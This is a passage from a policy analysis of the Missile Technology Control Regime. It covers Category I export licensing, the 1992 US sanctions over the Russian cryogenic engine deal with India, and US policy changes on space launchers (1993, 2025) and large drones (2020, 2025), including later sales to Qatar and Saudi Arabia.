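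Over the same five years the State Department issued 786 licenses for cruise missiles, drones and related items. One was for a complete Predator B, a large drone that GAO called state-of-the-art. Another 27 covered technical data, services and parts for the Predator, and 7 covered similar support for the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone. GAO gave neither the buyer nor the reason when it described the Predator B license. It did list the general aims of US policy, which were to support allies and regional security, improve relations with buyers, and keep the US arms industry healthy. Those aims could justify almost any sale to a friendly country, so they do not explain why a particular export was exceptional.

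The best-known Tomahawk approvals for allies came later. The United States Studies Centre's *US MTCR reform and its implications for Australian industry and defence* lists Japan, Australia and the Netherlands as recipients and connects the approvals to US rule changes that began in 2018. It also mentions drones for India. Tom Karako, who directs missile defense research at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), defended such sales in CSIS's *MTCR Reform* (2025), arguing that allies with long-range conventional weapons strengthen deterrence and so reduce the pressure for nuclear proliferation. His argument gives the buyer's identity more weight than the missile's range, whereas the Guidelines apply the same presumption to every buyer.

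Governments have rarely said when they thought a buyer had overcome the presumption. Christopher Ford of the State Department complained in New Paradigms Forum in 2020 that partners had "not been very forthcoming about cases, if any". Ford thought most observers had come to treat the presumption as a simple prohibition. He also referred to a US commitment to notify partners before Category I transfers. Other governments may therefore know of exceptions that the public does not, but exporters cannot use private notices as precedents.

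### Checks after delivery

A government that approves a Category I export is supposed to take responsibility for ensuring that the item is used only for its stated purpose. GAO's findings suggest governments did little to check. The State Department made post-shipment visits for only 4 of its 786 licenses, and 3 of those visits revealed problems. It made no visits for the 480 licenses that carried conditions. The official in charge of the Defense Department's monitoring program knew of no checks on the transferred cruise missiles.

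The State Department replied that it also learned of misuse from intelligence, embassies, law enforcement and companies. One of its licensing officials said many of the items were going to well-known users in friendly countries. It is reasonable to inspect such users less often, but 129 of the licenses covered countries outside the MTCR, such as Egypt, Israel and India.

European practice was similar. British officials told GAO that they had no institutional system for post-shipment visits, and French officials said they relied on routine military and technical contacts with buyers. Only South Africa reported regular checks on cruise missiles and drones. These findings cover exports in both categories, but they suggest that the seller's promise of responsibility was weaker in practice than on paper.

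### Refusals and abandoned programs

The MTCR's supporters point to programs that suppliers helped stop, such as the Condor II, a ballistic missile that Argentina developed with Iraq and Egypt in the 1980s. Payne called technology from Germany, Italy and Austria "crucial" to the project. SNIA BPD, a Fiat subsidiary, shipped electronic components to the project through front companies, and German firms and individuals helped design and develop the missile.

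The Condor II project failed, and Argentina joined the MTCR in 1993. The regime's contribution to that failure is uncertain. The project depended on a small number of foreign companies, so tighter controls in their home countries could seriously damage it. Italy passed a stricter arms export law in July 1990, and Germany tightened its controls after the 1991 Gulf War. But that war also crippled Iraq, one of the project's partners, and by May 1991 Argentina's president was in conflict with the country's air force over the missile. Either development might have ended the Condor II without the MTCR. The regime's members also had a poor early record, since some of the project's main suppliers came from two of the regime's seven founding countries.

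Payne gives two clearer cases of pressure on suppliers. In 1989 the United States objected when the French-led company Arianespace offered Viking rocket engines to Brazil, and Arianespace withdrew the offer even though France insisted the engines were for a space launcher. In 1992 the British government pressed British Aerospace to leave an Egyptian joint venture that was trying to extend the range of Scud missiles. In both cases a government intervened while a sale or partnership was under discussion, so the effect is easier to trace than in a program that collapsed over several years.

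U.S. diplomacy to stop transfers of cruise missile and drone items had mixed results. GAO identified at least 14 cases in which the United States approached a foreign government about a proposed or actual transfer. The United States stopped the transfer in five cases, failed in two and claimed partial success in one. In the other six, the effort was still under way or officials did not know the result. Nine of the 14 cases involved items on the MTCR's list, and in six of those nine the United States was approaching a fellow MTCR partner.

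### Did the MTCR slow the spread of missiles?

Most published assessments are cautiously favorable. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *The political side of missiles* calls the regime "moderately effective" and credits it with restricting access to key technologies. Payne judged the European compliance record of the 1990s "generally positive" after the scandals of the previous decade. Karako, who wants to loosen the rules, still thinks the regime raised the cost of some missile programs, reversed others, and shaped the 2004 agreement on which missiles Libya could keep.

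These are expert judgments based on selected cases. None is backed by a count of delayed programs or a comparison with similar countries that faced no controls. A proper test would have to estimate how many missiles countries would have acquired without the MTCR, allow for wars, budgets, alliances and changes of government, and include sales that nobody proposed.

The number of countries with cruise missiles also does not show whether the controls worked. GAO reported that at least 70 countries had cruise missiles by 2004, but most of these were short-range anti-ship weapons that the Category I presumption was never meant to stop. Land-attack missiles were much rarer, and at least 12 countries were developing them. US Air Force intelligence expected six "countries of concern" to have them by 2005, up from three in 2000. That growth could mean that the controls failed or that they prevented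 a larger increase.

One objection is that buyers could go to suppliers outside the regime. China sold Saudi Arabia CSS-2 ballistic missiles in 1987, more than two decades before the Storm Shadow contract. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* adds that the US government found in 1991 and again in 1993 that China had transferred missile components to Pakistan. The same report offers some evidence of restraint, since the US government made no further finding after the Saudi sale that China had supplied complete missiles to another country. "Complete missiles" here presumably means ballistic missiles, because GAO lists Chinese sales of anti-ship cruise missiles to Iran and Iraq.

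Ford blamed countries outside the regime for the worst missile proliferation but thought partners should keep refusing to sell the most dangerous systems, even if others won some of the sales. Karako argued that Western restraint had itself encouraged new suppliers. That argument is more persuasive for weapons that many countries can make, where a refusal mainly changes who gets the order, than for advanced missiles that only a few can build.

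Domestic development is the other rival explanation. In a paper for the French research institute Ifri, cruise missile specialist Dennis Gormley described a surge of new land-attack programs between 2004 and 2007. Satellite navigation, digital maps and small computers had become commercial products, so export officials could no longer keep these key technologies off the market.

Gormley still saw some use in controls, because building a long-range missile took skill in fitting the systems together as well as the parts themselves. In 2002 Iraq set out to turn a Chinese anti-ship missile into a land-attack missile with a range of 1,000 km. Its engineers had already spent years extending the original missile's range, but they expected to need three to five more, and Gormley thought even that estimate was too optimistic. After six months they had little more than a computer simulation. Iraq did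 manage cruder conversions, and GAO reports that it fired two of them at Kuwait.

Countries that succeeded often had foreign help with that work. Gormley believed that China had helped with Pakistan's Babur, a missile with a reported range of 700 km that Pakistan called its own design. Programs that look domestic may therefore depend on outside engineers, whom governments could try to restrict. Specialists from Russia, itself an MTCR partner, helped India build BrahMos.

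## Space rockets and allied missile programs: the 1993 and 2025 US policies

Partners in the Black Shaheen dispute disagreed about the missile's range, but governments can agree that a satellite launcher exceeds both Category I thresholds and still disagree about whether to help build it. Launchers and long-range ballistic missiles need much the same engines, stages and guidance. A missile also needs a re-entry vehicle to protect its warhead, but a country that can put a satellite into orbit has already solved most of the other problems. Shearer (1997), in *Space Launch Vehicle Export Policy and The Struggle between National Security Policy*, an essay for the US National War College, points out that a Soviet intercontinental missile launched Sputnik and that the American Titan, Atlas and Delta launchers evolved from missiles.

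For the same reason, few launcher programs benefit from the MTCR Guidelines' assurance that partners do not mean to impede national space programs. In a 1993 RAND study that Shearer quotes, Brian Chow advised against helping a country build launchers even if it promised to give up ballistic missiles. A government could keep that promise while its engineers learned to build rockets, and then start building missiles.

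Inspections have the same weakness, because inspectors might confirm that a factory makes only launchers but cannot remove what its engineers have learned. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (1993), Under Secretary of State Bartholomew offered to lift sanctions on South Africa if it built only "peaceful" launchers, accepted some form of inspection and followed the MTCR's export rules. Other US officials had doubts about the offer.

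### Russia's rocket engines for India

In 1991 Glavkosmos, the commercial arm of the Soviet space industry, agreed to supply India with two cryogenic rocket engines and the associated technology, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Russia Transfer of Missiles, Missile Technology and Submarines Reported by the Press*. The engines burn liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen. The Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) wanted them for the upper stage of a launcher that would carry communications satellites.

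The engine produced about 70,000 newtons of thrust and could burn for 600 seconds at a time, for a total impulse of about 42 million newton-seconds. That is nearly 40 times the 1.1 million newton-seconds at which the 1996 Annex placed a rocket engine in Category I.

The Wire Science argues that the US objection made no sense, because armed forces need missiles at short notice and a cryogenic engine takes days to fuel and load onto a rocket. This is a good reason to doubt that India wanted the engine for a missile. But the Annex classifies engines by performance, and an engineer who learns to make one kind of large engine may be able to use some of that knowledge on another.

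On May 11, 1992, the United States sanctioned Glavkosmos and ISRO, banning for two years US-licensed exports to both organizations, imports from them, and US government contracts with them. In the State Department's *U.S. Sanctions Imposed on Russian, Indian Space Groups* (1992), deputy spokesman Richard Boucher said that all MTCR partners had found the deal inconsistent with the Guidelines. Neither Russia nor India was a partner at the time, though Russia had agreed to follow the rules, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Indo-Russian Space Deal Draws US Ire* reported. The United States imposed the sanctions under a law about missile trade between countries outside the regime.

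Boucher rejected the argument about satellites. "There's no way to draw the line between peaceful and non-peaceful purposes," he told reporters, according to Scherr (1992), in *Missile Technology Sale Draws U.S. Sanctions*. The words "regardless of their purpose" did not take effect in the Guidelines until the following January, so US officials were applying that principle before partners had put it in writing. Scherr also reports Boucher saying that the regime forbade the sale, which is stronger than a presumption of denial, at least for finished engines.

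The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026) quotes S. Chandrashekhar, an ISRO official at the time of the deal, as saying that it "clearly violated the provisions of MTCR" and that colleagues would not listen to his warnings.

Russia gave way in July 1993 and agreed to supply ready-made engines but no further technology or production facilities, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Russians Up in Arms About Cancellation of Rocket Deal*, which put the original contract at about $350 million. In return, the United States offered Russia access to the commercial satellite launch market and a part in its space station program. Glavkosmos said it had already transferred about 80 percent of the technology and that the Indians were "ready to produce". A US diplomatic source replied that the Indians could not complete the engines without the rest. In September, Russia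 formally agreed to follow the MTCR's standards in its missile-related exports, as the White House announced in *U.S.-Russian Missile Export Controls Agreement* (1993).

Under the revised contract, according to FlightGlobal, Russia would supply India with seven flight engines and two mock-ups for ground tests, instead of two engines and the technology to build them. Washington had therefore accepted the export of large engines to a country outside the regime for a civilian purpose, even though it had said a year earlier that no one could separate civilian from military uses. It still refused to accept the transfer of production know-how. That was sensible, since India would use up each Russian engine in a launch but could have kept using the know-how to build more.

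The settlement delayed India's program but did not end it. India sped up work on its own cryogenic engine, and its launcher flew with Russian engines from 2001 to 2010. The case is weak evidence for what a presumption of denial can achieve alone, because the United States also used sanctions and commercial rewards.

### The 1993 policy

Between April and December 1992, while the US government was pressing Russia over India, US companies filed 14 license applications to help build launchers in Italy, Spain and Australia, all MTCR partners. Shearer used documents and interviews with officials to reconstruct the dispute that followed.

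The State Department wanted to approve the applications. Its officials argued that the MTCR did not cover trade among partners, that three allies posed little risk, and that countries needed some reward for joining. The first argument was wrong, because the Guidelines make no exception for partners. Some State officials expected the projects to fail commercially anyway.

The Defense Department wanted to deny them. It argued that launchers and missiles had no significant technical differences, that safeguards would not work, and that approval would make it hard to refuse the next applicant or to ask other governments to refuse theirs. Paul Wolfowitz, then the under secretary of defense for policy, compared space launchers to "peaceful nuclear weapons".

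An interagency group deadlocked for six months, and three rounds of National Security Council meetings did not settle the matter. In the last round, on January 8, 1993, officials agreed to leave it to the incoming Clinton administration. The State Department then persuaded council staff to send President George H. W. Bush a decision paper without the Defense Department's involvement. Bush approved all 14 exports on the night of January 19, his last in office, on the understanding that they would not set a precedent. The council recorded the decision the next morning, during Clinton's inauguration.

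President Clinton adopted a stricter general policy that September. The White House's *Nonproliferation And Export Control Policy* (1993) contains four commitments on launchers:

- The United States would keep a strong presumption of denial for exports of complete launchers and major components to any country.
- It would not support the development or purchase of launchers by countries outside the MTCR.
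- It would not encourage new launcher programs in partner countries, because it had doubts about both the proliferation risk and the economic viability of such programs.
- It would consider exports of other MTCR-controlled items for partners' peaceful launch programs case by case.

The first commitment matches the Guidelines, but the second and third go further. Under the 1993 policy, the United States could reject an application because of the program it was for, before examining the buyer, use and assurances. A program was "new" if the United States had not supported it before the MTCR began in 1987, so a partner such as South Korea started at a disadvantage it could not remove.

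The same approach applied to weapons. In *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy*, Vann Van Diepen, a former senior nonproliferation official at the State Department, writes that the United States generally exported only to the strategic missile programs of Britain and France and to the launcher programs of Japan and the European Space Agency. It traditionally refused all Category I exports to countries outside the regime, with exceptions such as Israel's Arrow missile defense program, which predated the MTCR. Breaking Defense's *New Biden MTCR policy will free long-range missile tech, space launcher sales* (2025) adds that India received an exception for launchers in 2005, eleven years before it joined the regime.

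### The January 2025 memorandum

President Biden replaced this policy with a National Security Memorandum on January 3, 2025, less than three weeks before leaving office. His national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, disclosed the change in New Delhi three days later. Defense Daily's *Biden Memo Offers More Flexibility for Launch Vehicles, UAS* describes the memorandum as classified, so the last column of the table relies on the only public accounts, a White House summary and officials' comments.

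| Proposed US export | MTCR Guidelines | US policy from 1993 | US policy from January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers and their major parts, to an MTCR partner | Strong presumption to deny | Same presumption, and no encouragement of "new" programs | Case-by-case review for "select and vetted" programs |
| Launchers and their major parts, to a country outside the MTCR | Strong presumption to deny | No support | Apparently the same review, if the program qualifies |
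| Category I military missiles, to an MTCR partner | Strong presumption to deny | No encouragement of programs that the US had not backed before 1987 | More flexible review for "certain partners" |
| Category I military missiles, to a country outside the MTCR | Strong presumption to deny | No support | Still no support, as a general policy |
| Complete Category I production facilities | Banned | Banned | Excluded |

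**Eligible systems.** Biden told agencies to allow "increased flexibility for case-by-case review" of certain Category I military missiles, drones and launchers, which the summary does not identify. The strong presumption of denial seems to remain in place. Pranay Vaddi and Ola Craft, who had recently served on the National Security Council, write in CSIS's *Revising Missile Controls Is Necessary to Help Allies* that the guidance sets out for licensing officials when an export may overcome the presumption. This addresses the main gap in the Guidelines, which do not define a "rare" occasion. But applicants cannot read the guidance, and if a standing group of allies can regularly qualify, approvals will probably not stay rare.

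**Eligible recipients.** The main provision covers "certain partners with strong export control systems", where "partners" seems to mean friends of the United States rather than members of the MTCR. The White House named no countries, but said the change would help carry out AUKUS, the security pact between Australia, Britain and the United States. A former official told Breaking Defense that the change was also written with South Korea in mind, and Sullivan's choice of New Delhi suggests that India qualifies.

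Countries outside the regime gain less. The White House kept a general policy of not supporting their "development or acquisition" of Category I military missiles, which on its face covers buying a finished missile as well as building one. It expressly excluded space launchers from that restriction and did not mention drones, so it is unclear how the policy applies to a friendly non-member that wants a large drone.

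The public summary does not define a strong export control system. Vaddi and Craft point to Britain and Australia, which improved their controls under AUKUS, as a model for other countries. In *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform* (2025), Sean Wilson, a former White House space official, and Clayton Swope urged the government to publish a list of eligible countries and the changes that others would need to make. They proposed starting with NATO members and other treaty allies, major non-NATO allies, India, and frontline countries such as Ukraine, but excluding any whose controls left an unacceptable risk of diversion. They opposed requiring MTCR membership because that would shut out Israel and Taiwan.

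Without a published standard, a government that wants to qualify cannot tell whether it should pass a new law, hire more inspectors or tighten its rules on re-export. The condition might still help US officials screen applications, but it gives other countries less reason to improve their controls than a published standard would.

Biden's 2025 policy excluded complete production facilities that would let a country make a Category I system independently. This keeps to the Guidelines' ban on transfers that could create new suppliers. In CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, Tom Karako nonetheless calls the exclusion unfortunate. He thinks that if the United States helped Japan and Australia produce Tomahawks, for example, it would serve all three countries and get the missiles to the two allies sooner.

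The exclusion may also be worded more narrowly than the ban. A plant that makes only large rocket motors cannot produce a whole missile, so it might fall outside the exclusion as the White House summarized it. The Guidelines would still forbid transferring the plant, because the motors are Category I items. Van Diepen reads the new policy as reaffirming the full ban, and the White House said its support would be consistent with the Guidelines, so the difference may exist only in the summary.

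### What happened to the policy by late 2026

A memorandum of this kind stays in force under later presidents until one of them overturns it. The Trump administration appears to have kept this one. In September 2025 it changed how the United States reviews drone exports but did not extend that change to missiles or launchers. Karako later wrote that it was unclear whether agencies had meaningfully implemented the January 2025 changes. He also described a bill in Congress that would go much further by removing the presumption of denial for NATO members, major non-NATO allies and the Five Eyes intelligence partners.

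Two developments in August 2026 pointed toward more loosening. *США намерены упростить экспортный контроль за вооружениями* (2026), from the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, reported that a new White House strategy left open the possibility of further easing limits on missile technology exports to close allies. On August 20, President Trump issued a National Space Transportation Policy, which replaced one from 2013. He gave the State and Commerce departments 120 days, until December 18, to update export controls on space transportation so that US companies could sell more to allies and partners. Any changes must be consistent with nonproliferation interests, and the departments must repeat the exercise every two years.

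In CSIS's *(Still) Awaiting Launch*, Wilson welcomed the deadline but wrote that three administrations' policy changes remained "largely unimplemented" in the regulations that exporters use. The State and Commerce departments had issued draft space rules in 2024, but companies complained that the State Department's draft did not account for what foreign competitors already sold. A company planning a launcher project with an ally in late 2026 therefore still faced largely the old regulations, despite encouraging presidential statements.

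### The dispute over the memorandum

Supporters of the 2025 policy say that US officials had turned a presumption of denial into a ban. Vaddi and Craft describe companies that thought an application was not worth preparing. The claim is plausible, since missile-related applications doubled when Commerce switched to a presumption of approval for some Indian and Pakistani buyers in 2000. But the claim fits launchers better than weapons, because the 1993 policy openly disfavored most foreign launcher programs, while the United States did license a Predator B drone and later approved Tomahawks for several allies.

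The former official who spoke to Breaking Defense complained that, under the old policy, the United States refused to sell Britain and Australia liquid-fueled rocket stages while working with them on nuclear-powered submarines armed with conventional missiles. Wilson and Swope write that other countries never read the Guidelines so strictly, and that US refusals encouraged South Korea to rely on Russian suppliers for space technology. If so, the United States lost business and influence without keeping rockets out of South Korea.

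Van Diepen's main objection is that the new policy undermines the principle that launchers and missiles are interchangeable, which Western governments relied on when they opposed launcher programs in Iran and North Korea. The policy allows the United States to support a launcher in a friendly country outside the MTCR while refusing to support a military missile there. This implies that officials can tell the two apart, but Boucher told India and Russia in 1992 that nobody could.

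Vaddi and Craft do not really dispute the technical point. They observe that India, Japan and Australia had launcher programs in 1987 and that all three have since acquired ballistic missiles. They argue that these are trusted countries whose rockets help the United States, for instance by carrying its military payloads into orbit. That is a reason to treat trusted countries differently, but it does not show that launchers differ technically from missiles.

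Wilson and Swope suggest a technical distinction between liquid-fueled and solid-fueled launchers. The Indian engine shows the appeal and limits of this idea. A rocket that takes days to prepare is a poor weapon, but guidance and staging skills transfer to missiles whatever the fuel, and many ballistic missiles, including the Scud, burn liquid fuel.

Van Diepen also warns that other suppliers will claim the same "national discretion" to help their own friends, including US adversaries, and describe the exports as space technology. Supporters can reply that this is already happening. In 2025 Wilson and Swope cited a US warning that Russia, an MTCR partner, intended to share advanced space technology with North Korea, and Russia probably didn't need an American precedent to do so. Van Diepen's warning has more force for suppliers that still take US objections into account. When the United States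 objected to the French offer of rocket engines to Brazil in 1989, the French-led seller withdrew it. A similar objection would be harder to make now that US policy allows such exports to chosen friends.

Van Diepen may have been on the other side in 1992. Shearer traces the push to approve the 14 licenses to the unnamed director of the State Department's Office of Weapons Proliferation Policy, and a note in the essay gives Van Diepen that title at the time of a 1996 interview. Even if he was the director then, the positions are compatible, because those exports went to three MTCR partners, while much of the criticism in 2025 is about countries outside the regime.

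Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon nonproliferation official, told Breaking Defense that sharing missile technology with friends was a policy choice, but that the White House was wrong to present it as nonproliferation. Vaddi and Craft answer that allies with strong conventional missiles have less reason to seek nuclear weapons. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association worried that announcing the new policy in India would undercut US efforts to talk Pakistan out of building long-range missiles.

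The two sides also disagree about the effect on American companies. Van Diepen expects US exports to help foreign competitors grow, while Vaddi and Craft think those competitors will grow anyway and buy their parts elsewhere. The government has published no figures on approvals or processing times under the memorandum to show whether licensing is as fast as promised. Vaddi and Craft proposed test projects with close allies, such as a European program to develop long-range missiles, to find out how efficiently licensing works under the new policy.

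## Large drones: the 2018 proposal and the 2020 and 2025 US policies

The January 2025 memorandum eased Category I exports for chosen buyers. The United States had started earlier with drones, arguing that slow unmanned aircraft did not deserve a presumption of denial, whoever the buyer was. In 2018 it asked its MTCR partners to agree. When they did not, it changed its own licensing policy in 2020 and went further in 2025.

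### How a missile threshold came to cover aircraft

The figures of 500 kg and 300 km date from a US Defense Department working group meeting on June 3, 1983. Tom Karako's CSIS paper reprints Richard Speier's account of the meeting. A specialist at Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, had estimated that the lightest nuclear payload a new nuclear power was likely to build would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kg. The group based the range on the Korean peninsula, the most compact region to which it expected nuclear-capable missiles to spread. A planner there would want to keep missiles well behind the front line and still hit targets well beyond it, which required a range of about 300 km.

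Neither figure depends on whether the vehicle is meant to return. The Annex therefore lists target drones and reconnaissance drones next to cruise missiles, and surveillance aircraft crossed the threshold as they grew larger. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* (Kimball 2020) gives the MQ-9 Reaper, which carries bombs and missiles, and the Global Hawk, which carries sensors, as examples of the drones at issue. The definition of range that partners adopted in 2002 makes the threshold easier to cross, because it counts the greatest one-way distance even for an aircraft that normally keeps enough fuel to fly home.

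The MTCR does not cover crewed aircraft. A government can therefore sell an F-16, which can deliver a nuclear bomb, without an exception to the regime's presumption of denial, but it needs one to sell the much slower Reaper drone.

There were still reasons to control large drones. According to the Congressional Research Service (CRS) report *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), experts have warned for at least 25 years that a hostile government could turn some drones into cruise missiles or use their technology to build such missiles. RAND reports from 2014 and 2018 played down that risk, and CRS found it unclear whether any country was buying drones for this purpose. Other observers worried that drones could spread chemical or biological agents.

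### The proposal to the partners

The United States presented a white paper on drones at the MTCR's 2017 plenary and followed it with a formal proposal at a meeting of technical experts in March 2018. Under the proposal, partners would treat drones with a maximum speed below 800 km/h as Category II items if the buyer gave assurances about their use. The proposal defined "cruise missile" so that cruise missiles would stay under the presumption of denial whatever their speed. It did not change the rules on production facilities.

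Christopher Ford, then an assistant secretary of state, explained the choice of speed in his July 2020 paper, published by New Paradigms Forum. All known cruise missiles fly faster than 800 km/h, as do hypersonic vehicles and most advanced combat drones. The drones that armies use for surveillance and border security mostly fly slower. The proposal also defined how to measure speed, to avoid another argument like the one over the Black Shaheen's range. Officials would use the speed limit that engineers already set when certifying an aircraft as safe to fly, calculated for still air in a standard atmosphere.

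Speed is a reasonable guide to the danger of an aircraft carrying a nuclear weapon, because air defenses have more time to shoot down a slow one. But low speed is little handicap for spraying a chemical or biological agent, and the Guidelines cover those weapons too, so speed is a poor guide to that danger.

As partners raised objections, American diplomats lowered the speed limit to 700 km/h and excluded drones specially designed for stealth from the exemption. The lower limit makes little difference to a defender, since a drone takes 22.5 minutes to cover 300 km at 800 km/h and just under 26 minutes at 700 km/h. Ford said the change to 700 km/h widened the speed gap between the exempted drones and the slowest cruise missiles.

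According to Ford, partners discussed the proposal at five meetings of technical experts, two meetings of their points of contact and two plenaries. The later plenary, in Auckland in October 2019, produced no consensus. Ford blamed "foot-dragging by some" and said a single country, such as "a bellicose geopolitical revisionist", could hold up any reform. He named no country, though Russia fits the description best.

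### Ford's argument about presumptions

On July 24, 2020, President Trump announced that the United States would apply the 800 km/h threshold unilaterally. Ford's paper, issued the same day, is the fullest published government defense of an exception to the Category I presumption of denial.

Ford began with the wording of the Guidelines, which contain one outright ban, on production facilities, and a presumption of denial for everything else in Category I. A presumption can, by its nature, be overcome. If it couldn't, Ford wrote, it would be "just an ordinary rule". He mainly compared it to the presumption of innocence. Courts could never convict anyone if no evidence could rebut that presumption, and a central purpose of criminal procedure is to decide fairly when the evidence is enough. He also pointed to US export controls on the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, under which officials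 presume denial for many products without banning them all.

On Ford's account, a government may therefore approve a Category I export when it has a compelling reason and the nonproliferation factors in the Guidelines support the sale. Partners had said little about any such exports, and Ford called the common habit of treating the presumption as a ban "a category mistake". The United States would correct this mistake by publishing one circumstance in which it considered the presumption overcome, which was that the item was a drone with a maximum speed under 800 km/h.

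Ford thought slow drones qualified because they posed little danger as carriers of nuclear weapons, and because refusing to export them did nothing to stop their spread when suppliers outside the regime would sell them anyway.

He also listed what would stay the same. The United States would still refuse to export production facilities and the technology to develop or produce complete Category I drones. Officials would review every application individually, with no presumption of approval, and would treat treaty allies and countries with strong export controls more favorably. A buyer would need US consent before arming an unarmed drone.

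### Can a government rebut a presumption for a whole class?

Ford was right about the text, and the record of earlier Category I exports supports his complaint about secrecy, but his conclusion does not follow from these points alone. A court overcomes the presumption of innocence for one defendant at a time, on evidence about that defendant. If a legislature declared it overcome for everybody accused of a minor offense, people would say it had abolished the presumption for those offenses. The United States did something similar in 2020 when it declared the presumption of denial overcome for every slow drone before anyone had applied.

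The Guidelines also allow Category I transfers only on "rare occasions". Ford mentions this limit when discussing the faster systems that would stay under the old approach. He does not explain how approvals could be rare under a standing exception for some of the most widely wanted American drones, when they would become ordinary if the policy worked as intended.

Over the previous two years, the United States had asked 34 other governments to amend the MTCR's controls, and they had not agreed. It then adopted much the same rule at home, with the original 800 km/h limit instead of the 700 km/h it had offered as a compromise. Ford said the US policy did not need the extra margin because it excluded cruise missiles anyway. BIS openly called the step a "Unilateral Modification to U.S. Licensing Policy for UAS" (unmanned aerial systems) in a heading of its *Change to the License Review Policy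 for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021).

Ford could have answered that the failed amendment would have changed the starting point for all 35 partners, while the 2020 policy governs only American exports. The Guidelines leave each transfer decision to the exporting government alone. An official who expects to decide many similar cases the same way may as well announce it. Announcing an exception also makes it easier to criticize.

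This defense shows that the United States was free to act, but it doesn't show that the rule stayed the same. The United States used its discretion over individual transfers to replace the presumption of denial for a whole class of them. It could have stayed closer to the text by publishing what applicants must prove about the buyer, the use and the safeguards, and requiring each applicant to prove it.

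### The Commerce Department rule of January 2021

BIS wrote the policy into its regulations on January 12, 2021, eight days before Trump left office. The drones kept their old entry on the control list, according to BIS's *UAV Policy FAQs*. Exporters still needed a license, and only the review policy changed.

For slow drones, the rule replaces the "material contribution" test that BIS applies to other missile technology. Read literally, that test would block almost every sale of a complete Category I drone, because the regulations count the drone itself as a missile. Officials instead ask whether the buyer will use the export to support weapons of mass destruction, or military activities contrary to US national security, and whether someone might divert it to such a use. BIS described this as the flexible review that Category II items already receive, though officials ask slightly different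 questions about those items. The strong presumption of denial still applies if officials conclude that a slow drone is intended to deliver weapons of mass destruction, or that there is a risk of diversion to that use.

Two details of the rule do not fully match what Ford had promised and proposed. The rule extends case-by-case review to missile-technology items for designing, developing or producing slow drones, including foreign-made ones. Ford had said the United States would keep refusing technology to produce complete Category I drones. The rule makes no exception for that technology, although BIS could still refuse these applications. The rule also gives a maximum airspeed but omits the method for measuring it that the United States had offered its partners.

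BIS expected only 20 more license applications a year. It thought the old policy had deterred some exporters, but American companies made few civilian drones that large. Most of the commercially important cases involved military drones, which the State Department licenses. The Biden administration kept the 2020 policy.

### Drones as fighter aircraft

On September 15, 2025, the State Department announced that it would review requests to export drones much as it reviews requests for manned fighter aircraft. Stone and Catchpole reported in *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had approved the change, and they gave the F-16 as the comparison. Kuramitsu (2025) reported in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* that the department had told congressional committees on September 3 it would be able to process sales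 more efficiently and open new markets.

The legal reasoning behind the 2025 policy differs from that of 2020. Under the earlier policy, the United States accepted that a Reaper was a Category I item facing a strong presumption of denial, and then declared the presumption overcome. The 2025 policy treats the Reaper like a fighter aircraft for review purposes. Fighter aircraft face no presumption of denial under the MTCR, so there is none to overcome. In *US Department of State Eases Military Drone Export Review Policy*, the law firm Blank Rome described the change as a departure from the longstanding way of applying the MTCR to drones.

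| | 2018 proposal | 2020 policy | 2025 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones covered | Under 800 km/h, later under 700 km/h and not stealthy | Under 800 km/h | Military drones; published accounts mention no speed limit |
| Presumption of denial | Would cease to apply to them for every partner | Declared overcome by the United States | Does not arise if drones count as aircraft |
| Review | Category II | Category II | As for manned fighters, under US conventional arms policy |
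| Consent of other partners | Needed and not obtained | Not needed, in the US view | Not needed, in the US view |

The aircraft comparison makes good practical sense because a Reaper takes off from a runway, drops the same kinds of bombs as a fighter and lands again. Karako argues that the choice between the two comparisons is older than the MTCR. In 1978 and 1979, American arms control officials suggested putting ballistic missiles at the top of a list of "weapons of ill repute", and by 1982 the US government was treating the spread of missiles more like the spread of nuclear weapons than like the sale of fighters. On this view, drones were wrongly placed under restrictions designed for ballistic missiles such as Scuds.

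The MTCR's text does not support treating large drones like manned aircraft. Partners named reconnaissance drones in Category I and excluded only manned aircraft, so the rules distinguish an F-16 from a Reaper by the presence of a pilot. The 2020 policy at least used the Guidelines' own concept of a presumption, but the wording offers no equivalent support for the 2025 policy. The State Department nevertheless said that the MTCR remained an important part of US national security policy and that its own reviews would consider nonproliferation.

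The 2025 policy changed less for the Reaper than press reports suggested. The Reaper flies well under 800 km/h, so US policy had exempted it from the presumption of denial since 2020, and military drones were already going through the conventional arms review that the State Department invoked in 2025. A missile-specific layer of procedure seems to have remained after 2020. Karako writes that the first Trump administration let the State Department's nonproliferation offices define how to carry out the 2020 policy, and that the new process added delays and conditions. If so, changing the default accomplished less than intended because officials could apply the new default almost as cautiously as the old one. The 2025 policy should matter more for fast jet-powered drones, which the 2020 policy had left under the presumption.

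### The sales that followed

The Congressional Research Service lists France, Italy, Germany and the United Kingdom, all MTCR partners, as recipients of American Category I drones. Qatar, which is outside the regime, is the best test of the newer policies. It tried to buy MQ-9Bs, a newer version of the Reaper, while Biden was president but did not get approval, even though the 2020 policy was in force throughout. In March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, the State Department gave initial approval for eight armed MQ-9Bs, AP reported. The package was worth about $1.96 billion and included 110 Hellfire missiles and 300 bombs of 500 pounds each, according to Quwa's *US State Department OK’s $1.96bn Qatar MQ-9B Drone Deal*.

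The approval came almost six months before the policy of treating drones as fighter aircraft. Two administrations therefore decided the same request differently under the same default. This suggests that once the presumption of denial was gone, relations with the buyer mattered more than the review policy.

Saudi Arabia asked for more than 100 MQ-9s in the spring of 2025. Stone and Catchpole wrote that the September change would unlock the sale, which might form part of a $142 billion arms deal announced that May. Both Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had failed to get large American drones before 2020. In September 2026 the State Department approved a potential sale to Saudi Arabia of F-35s, the most advanced fighter the United States exports (Reuters, *US clears way for $24.3 billion fighter jet sale to Saudi Arabia*, 2026). If officials judge drones by the same standard, they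 will find it hard to justify refusing the kingdom MQ-9s.

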